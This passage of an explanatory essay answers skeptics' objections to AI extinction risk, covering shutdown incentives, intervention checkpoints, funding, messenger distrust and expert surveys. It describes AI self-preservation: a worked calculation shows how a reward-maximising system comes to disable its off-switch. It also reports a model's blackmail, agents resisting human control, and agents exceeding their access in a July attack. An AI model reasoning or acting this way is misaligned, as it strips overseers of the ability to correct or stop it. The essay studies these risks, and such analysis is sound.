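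Suppose a system gets a reward of 1 for finishing a task and 0 if someone interrupts it, and the chance of a shutdown is 20%. If it accepts shutdown, its average reward is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8. If it can guarantee finishing by disabling the switch, and the lost time reduces its reward by 0.05, it gets 0.95. Avoiding shutdown gives a higher average reward whenever doing so reduces the reward by less than 0.2.

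Nobody in this example set out to punish shutdown. An interrupted run earns 0 simply because the work is unfinished, so the mistake that the interviewee thought developers would have to make is an easy one. The remedy the interviewee suggested does work in the example, though:

| Average reward | Accepts shutdown | Avoids shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Interrupted runs count as 0 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Training leaves interrupted runs out | 1.00 | 0.95 |

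Once interrupted runs are discarded, every remaining run of the accepting system ends in success, and disabling the switch only loses 0.05. Training would therefore slightly favor leaving the switch alone. Discarding those runs would also give a system that is about to fail an incentive to provoke a shutdown, because it could improve its average by getting the run thrown out.

A system that plans could still work out the subgoal of avoiding shutdown for itself. Training on uninterrupted runs might give it the aim "finish the task" or the aim "finish the task unless someone stops me". Both aims lead to the same behavior in every run that counts toward training, so they get the same scores. The difference matters once people put the system to work and might switch it off. Even if its objective never mentions shutdown, a system with the first aim could do the calculation above and find that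 0.95 is higher than 0.8, as long as its model of the world includes the fact that a computer without power can't finish the task.

The objection is therefore wrong about what is possible, but the example doesn't show which aim a real system will have. Claude's blackmail suggests that a model can also learn self-preservation from ordinary text, without any developer intending it. On the other hand, several of the Hugging Face agents resisted human control but showed little interest in saving themselves. Cotra reports that they ended their own runs early after volunteering for experiments that helped the group.

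### How many things have to go wrong?

Some interviewees thought a catastrophe needed too many separate failures. One listed five things that a person would have to believe to take the threat seriously:

1. There is a point beyond which humanity can no longer prevent its own eradication.
2. Nobody can detect that point until after passing it.
3. Humanity has not passed it yet.
4. Action today can meaningfully reduce the chance of reaching it.
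5. People can work out what to do, and do it.

The interviewee did not believe all five conditions and so was "not all that worried". A person can reasonably think each condition is likely and still expect at least one to be false, because the probabilities multiply. If each condition has an 80% chance of being true, given that the ones before it are, the chance that all five are true is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. At 50% each, it is about 3%.

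But the last two conditions are about whether action helps, not whether the danger exists. Without them, the figures rise to 51% and 12.5%. The third condition doesn't belong in an estimate of the danger either, because if it is false, humanity is already doomed. Even the second is unnecessary, since people can see a warning and carry on, as OpenAI's staff did in June. The danger requires only a point of no return and a real chance of reaching it. The full list makes more sense as a test of whether to work on the problem, and even 3% may be enough to justify that work when everyone's life is at stake.

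Swoboda and colleagues examine a related argument, which they call "checkpoints for intervention". Before a superintelligent AI could destroy humanity, people would have to build it, give up control of the resources it needs, automate the whole economy, let it have weapons of mass destruction and fail to shut it down. People could choose differently at each checkpoint and so prevent the disaster.

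If five safeguards each have a 20% chance of failing, independently of one another, all five fail about once in 3,000 times. If one cause can defeat them all, the chance that they all fail may be close to 20%. Swoboda and colleagues argue that superintelligence would be such a cause. They say it could earn its own money, hack into weapons systems and anticipate a shutdown, so the four checkpoints that come after its creation offer little protection. This reply will not persuade someone who doubts that intelligence brings that much power, but the July attack shows the pattern on a small scale. Nobody granted the agents access to one another, the internet or Hugging Face, but they used each success to reach the next.

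That leaves the decision whether to build such a system at all, which Swoboda and colleagues consider more promising. People would have to recognize a dangerous AI in advance and cooperate to avoid building it. Swoboda and colleagues are pessimistic about cooperation because no leading AI company joined the six-month pause that an open letter called for in 2023. OpenAI has since given some reason for hope by pausing part of the training of its newest models and keeping its largest planned run on hold after the July attack. But it did so alone, after its agents had already broken into another company.

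### Do the benefits outweigh the risks?

One interviewee expected AI to solve more problems than it created, as earlier technologies had despite grave warnings. The historical record is some evidence for this view, but it could not include a technology that wiped out humanity, because no one would have survived to record it.

Large benefits also don't make extinction less likely, except where AI helps prevent some other disaster. Suppose AI cut the risk of extinction from pandemics and war from 3% to 1% but added a new 5% risk. The total would double, from 3% to about 6%. Someone might accept that increase for the sake of cures and wealth, but the choice is rarely between AI with its present risks and no AI. Someone who expects enormous benefits also has more reason to fund safety work, so that people survive to enjoy them.

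## Why did they think AI safety work was overrated, and how did readers answer?

Most of the remaining objections in Trötzmüller's collection concern AI safety as a cause. Some are about whether the work needs more people, whether it can succeed and what else the money could fund. Others are about the evidence for the risk and the people who warn of it.

### Are enough people already working on it?

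Some interviewees admired AI safety researchers so much that they saw no need for more of them. One had "a lot of faith in them" and expected them to prevent the threat. Another thought that current and expected resources would probably be enough to fix the problem.

Trevor Levin replied in the comments that people who rejected almost every other claim in the collection still stayed out of AI safety because of this mistaken belief. A few weeks earlier, in *(Even) More Early-Career EAs Should Try AI Safety Technical Research*, Levin (2022) had estimated that only 100 to 200 people did technical safety research full-time. He suspected that EAs overestimated the number because these researchers were unusually visible in the community. EAs then compared themselves with the most fluent people around them and concluded that they were better suited to other work.

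That corrects the number of AI safety researchers, but one interviewee thought their competence made up for how few they were. However, even excellent researchers may fail if the problem is too hard or they have too little time.

Levin withdrew his recommendation in May 2023 because he had come to see alignment research as less tractable and policy as more tractable, not because he thought the researchers had the problem under control. He now wanted most early-career EAs to work on AI governance.

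Another interviewee had nearly the opposite worry, that EA was pushing people into a field with too few jobs and that they might feel guilty for not finding one. There is now good evidence that places are scarce. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that applications to MATS, a program that pairs early-career researchers with mentors, rose about 20-fold in three years, and getting in is now nearly as hard as getting into Harvard.

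Levin and this interviewee could both be right, because a field can have too few researchers for its problem and still attract more applicants than it can train or employ. Suppose a program takes the best 100 of 2,000 applicants. One more applicant makes a difference only if they are better than the hundredth, whom they would replace, and the gain is only the difference between those two people. This is a reason to hesitate before applying, but also a reason for donors to fund more places.

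### Can the work succeed?

One interviewee thought small institutes were unlikely to find anything important because they could not examine the models that leading companies were building. The interviewee credited the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, and Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute mainly with popularizing the problem, and wanted EA to spend its money on influencing the companies, their future staff, or regulators. Influencing AI companies is also safety work, so this is an argument about which safety work to fund. A commenter, niplav, wrote that outsiders wrongly equated the whole field with MIRI and related organizations.

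Independent institutes have since gained some of the missing access. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR study their most capable internal models and gave it nonpublic information about how the companies used them. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 model evaluation reports since March 2023, 12 of them in partnership with developers. METR accepts no payment for this work, but it accepts access and free use of models.

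Other evaluators often get much less access. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that evaluators typically have days rather than weeks and often cannot look inside the model. Two organizations had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The interviewee was right that access matters, but outsiders can sometimes get it.

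An interviewee with a background in international development wanted a theory of change, a step-by-step account of how an activity leads to its intended result. In that field, they said, nice-sounding ideas without evidence tend to fail and often make things worse. Another interviewee could read GiveWell's reports before donating but heard about AI safety mostly through analogies. A third objected to prizes worth thousands of dollars for imagining future worlds with AI, when the same money could save children's lives.

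These are some of the best objections in the collection. Researchers can test malaria nets by comparing villages that have them with villages that don't, but they can't test alignment research this way because there is only one world. They can measure smaller results, such as how much OpenAI's usual protections reduced its model's misbehavior, but nobody knows how much a result like that lowers the chance of extinction. Levin's change of mind suggests that even committed EAs were unsure which work would help.

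The objection about rogue researchers is weaker. One interviewee thought nobody could meaningfully reduce the risk because someone could always build AGI in secret, and asked how we would know that nobody had cloned a human. But scientists cloned a sheep in 1996, and nobody has credibly shown a cloned human since, so laws and professional norms can apparently hold back a technology for decades. Training a leading AI model also takes an enormous data center, which is harder to hide than a laboratory. Even if nobody could stop rogue researchers, they might account for only 2 percentage points of a 10% risk from AI, and the other 8 would still be worth reducing.

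### What else could the money do?

Several interviewees wanted more attention for narrow AI, meaning systems built for particular tasks. They pointed to targeted advertising and the way Facebook had divided society. Others worried about neglecting other existential risks, or about an ideology that could direct money to rich countries and away from people suffering now. One noted that AI safety had become a close second to global health in grants from Open Philanthropy, a major EA funder, and thought such a rise needed a proportionately strong justification.

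Where money should go depends on how much the next dollar reduces a risk, not on the size of the risk alone. Suppose $10 million could lower either a 5% risk to 4.995% or a 0.5% risk to 0.49%. The second reduction is twice as large, so the money would do twice as much good against the smaller risk. An EA could therefore believe that AI is the greatest danger and still fund work on pandemics. However, the same reasoning favors neglected problems, and AI safety was still neglected in 2022.

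The case for narrow AI depends more on what a person values. One interviewee who wanted to fund it conceded that it would do less to prevent extinction.

### Probabilities without data

One interviewee complained that writers such as Yudkowsky and the blogger Scott Alexander offered probabilities that reflected only their beliefs. That is largely true, because there are no past AI catastrophes from which to calculate a frequency. But skeptics, including the interviewee who called the risk "vanishingly small", have no such data either.

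Another wanted to know which AI systems had already gone wrong. The incidents of 2026 largely meet that request, but they are better evidence that AI agents break rules than that AI agents will kill everyone.

A third interviewee called the extinction scenarios an instance of Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which a stranger asks for your wallet and promises to use magic powers to save an enormous number of lives in return. You are almost certain the stranger is lying. But if you judge offers by multiplying probability by payoff, the stranger can always persuade you by promising more. Even if you put the chance at one in a quadrillion (10⁻¹⁵), a promise to save 10²⁰ lives has an expected value of 100,000 lives. Since handing over the wallet seems absurd, many people conclude that tiny probabilities unsupported by evidence should not decide what we do.

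Whether AI risk is like this depends on how small the probability is. In a 2022 survey of AI researchers by AI Impacts, the median respondent gave a 5% chance that advanced AI would have an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. A quarter said 0%, while 48% said at least 10%. These are opinions, but 5% is far more than one in a quadrillion, and people insure their homes against less likely disasters.

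Pascal's mugging is a more serious problem for the claim that a particular donation will help. GiveWell's donors have spent about $6,000 per life saved. At that rate, $1 billion would save about 170,000 people. To match that, counting only the 8 billion people now alive, $1 billion of AI safety work would have to lower the chance of extinction by about 0.002 percentage points, or 1 in 47,000. No experiment could detect such a small change, so donors have to rely on judgment. That is why the request for a theory of change deserves a good answer.

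### Distrusting the messengers

Many remarks were about the people who warn of AI risk. Interviewees described a cult around Yudkowsky and a "mind virus", the idea among people in tech that their work is the most important thing in history. Some said researchers gained jobs and status from the danger. One compared them to medical students who think they have the diseases they are studying. Another noticed that the arguments often led back to a few thinkers such as Bostrom and Yudkowsky, and that people outside EA did not seem to reach the same beliefs on their own.

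These are reasons to give the warnings less weight. Suppose that researchers whose salaries depend on the danger would be 90% likely to warn of it whether or not it was real. Their warning would then carry no information, so a listener should return to their earlier estimate of the danger, not a lower one. The listener can still examine any argument that doesn't depend on trusting the researchers.

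| Remark | Reason to distrust the messengers? | Reason to think the claim false? |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety looks like a cult | Yes | No |
| Researchers gain money and status from the danger | Yes | No |
| The belief comes from a few respected thinkers | Yes, because their followers' agreement is not independent | No |
| Most AI researchers are not alarmed | No | Yes, if they know the arguments |

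The forecaster Eli Lifland similarly divided his own hesitations in a July 2022 post that cited the interviews, asking which should affect his beliefs about AI risk. He judged some unjustified, including his taste for contrarian views, his wish to have children without fearing for them, and his dislike of Yudkowsky's writing style. He considered other reasons for doubt potentially justified, including Yudkowsky's past overconfidence about technology, the disagreement of many smart people, and the resemblance between AI risk and religious stories of doom or paradise. He gave that resemblance little weight because successful startups can look like cults too.

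Lifland also noticed that he distrusted AI experts because their conclusion was convenient for them, and everyone else because they lacked expertise. Since this gave him a reason to distrust everyone, it couldn't help him decide whom to believe. He still concluded that AI was the biggest known existential risk by a substantial margin.

Such suspicions persist. Transformer quotes Naomi Saphra, a researcher at Harvard, comparing academics' wariness of AI safety to suspicion of someone "trying to recruit you to their religion".

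A lack of alarm among well-informed people is some evidence about the danger. One interviewee was shocked that 41% of AI researchers thought safety already got enough attention. However, 69% of respondents to the AI Impacts survey wanted society to give safety research a higher priority.

Results like these depend heavily on who answers. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), people surveyed before an event at Harvard gave a median estimate of about 50% for extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5%.

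Another interviewee said that most of the public was "quite chill" about AI. That is no longer true in the United States, where Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of respondents were concerned about a potential threat to human survival. But public opinion is a weak guide to the danger either way. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern has risen from 42% to 61% among liberals since 2023 but stayed at around 45% among conservatives. Both groups have seen the same technology develop, so politics probably explains part of the change.

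### Better explanations

One interviewee asked for technical details instead of more short stories by Yudkowsky. niplav answered that more rigorous texts existed but that EAs did not recommend them enough. The examples were Ajeya Cotra's report on AI timelines, Joe Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI, Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and, to a lesser extent, Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible*. niplav admitted that skeptics might not bother with a report of more than 100 pages. Another commenter, Quadratic Reciprocity, had once been a skeptic and thought a shorter essay by Cotra would have been persuasive because it explained the problem in terms of machine learning.

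In *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* (December 2022), Gates and Burns had about 28 randomly selected researchers with papers at leading machine learning conferences rate Cotra's essay and seven other short items. The researchers rated how much they liked each item, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was. Posts by the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt came first, Cotra's essay seventh and a talk by Carlsmith last. Like some of Trötzmüller's interviewees, the participants wanted more empirical evidence and less speculation.

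niplav's recommendations might still work with skeptical EAs, who are a different audience from these participants. The participants followed a fixed reading order, so the pieces by Russell, Steinhardt and Sam Bowman that came first may have shaped their reactions to Carlsmith and Cotra. They watched or read 37 minutes of Carlsmith's talk, whereas niplav had recommended his full report.

A commenter added that some of the better-liked pieces were less direct about extinction, so a high rating may partly mean that a text's claims were easier to accept. Small differences in the ranking could easily be due to chance, such as the gap between Steinhardt's posts, which averaged 5.7 out of 7 for liking, and Gates's own talk, which averaged 5.4.

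Trötzmüller wanted to build something like Skeptical Science, a website that answers common arguments against climate science at several levels of difficulty. A commenter named Marshall objected that Skeptical Science corrects misinformation about a subject on which scientists largely agree. Marshall asked whether there was equal agreement about AI risk, and whether anyone had thoroughly refuted the skeptics' best arguments. Eli Rose replied that there was no such consensus, and that it was unclear who the experts should be. Rose thought AI researchers were perhaps the best choice, but said their job was to make local progress, not to forecast AI's effects on the world. Karnofsky's *AI Timelines* also discusses why there is no robust expert consensus on when transformative AI will arrive.

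Marshall concluded that a campaign to educate skeptics suits a mature field, but that people in a young field learn more by engaging with them, and suggested debates between prominent skeptics and proponents. That seems right, since the development worker who asked for a theory of change was raising a question that had not been settled.

In February 2023 Trötzmüller and Vael Gates published an interactive guide to the arguments. They based it mainly on Gates's interviews with 97 AI researchers, which took place in early 2022. Its five chapters cover:

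1. when generally capable AI will arrive;
2. the alignment problem;
3. instrumental incentives, such as an AI's reasons to avoid being switched off;
4. the ways in which AI might be dangerous;
5. work on safety.

Each chapter opens with an argument. Readers who disagree choose from a list of objections. They can then read a counterargument and say whether they find it plausible. The fourth chapter is a short interlude without counterarguments.

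The authors said they did not necessarily aim to convince anyone with the guide, but worried that its format might create resistance, because readers choose from a limited set of objections and then get a lot of text arguing against their choice. Trötzmüller also thought some of the arguments could be more rigorous. The guide answers objections without giving skeptics an equal chance to reply, which is the problem Marshall saw in Skeptical Science.

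### Does familiarity remove doubt?

If skeptics mostly lack information, better explanations should make them more worried. Gates's interviews offer some support for this. When Gates contacted the researchers again five to six months later, 51% reported a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said the interview had led them to do something new at work. But Gates had no comparison group, and the researchers who reported a lasting effect had not necessarily become more worried.

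A later survey, Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), asked 111 AI experts, mostly academics, to rate how well they knew four concepts from AI safety and four from machine learning. It then asked how far they agreed with nine statements about AI. Only 21% were at least fairly familiar with instrumental convergence, the argument that almost any goal gives an AI a reason to gather resources and avoid shutdown.

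The experts who knew more about safety tended to be more worried. Of those familiar with scalable oversight, meaning ways to supervise AI systems more capable than people, 15% agreed that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest.

Field suggests that some skepticism may come from unfamiliarity with the research. But the causation could run the other way, because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it. The relationship is also fairly weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated at −0.23 with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated, and so accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that belief (0.23² ≈ 0.05).

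The sample makes the result harder to interpret. Only about 10% of the people Field emailed responded, and those interested in AI safety may have been more likely to respond. The sample also included a few professional safety researchers, most of them from the fellowship program where Field did the study. There were probably seven of them, because their average scores all match multiples of one-seventh after rounding. They knew the concepts well and strongly rejected the idea that the risks are overstated, so they may account for part of the correlation.

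Field also ran an experiment, which is a better test of cause and effect. He randomly assigned each participant one of four passages to read. Three warned about advanced technology, and the fourth was a news article about AI that didn't mention AGI or extinction. Concern rose slightly afterward, but not enough to show that the readings had any effect. The result doesn't show that explanations are useless, because the passages took less than five minutes to read and only 87 people, about 22 per passage, reached the final part of the survey.

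Longer study doesn't always remove doubt, since three of Trötzmüller's interviewees had spent at least 150 hours on AI safety and still counted as skeptics.
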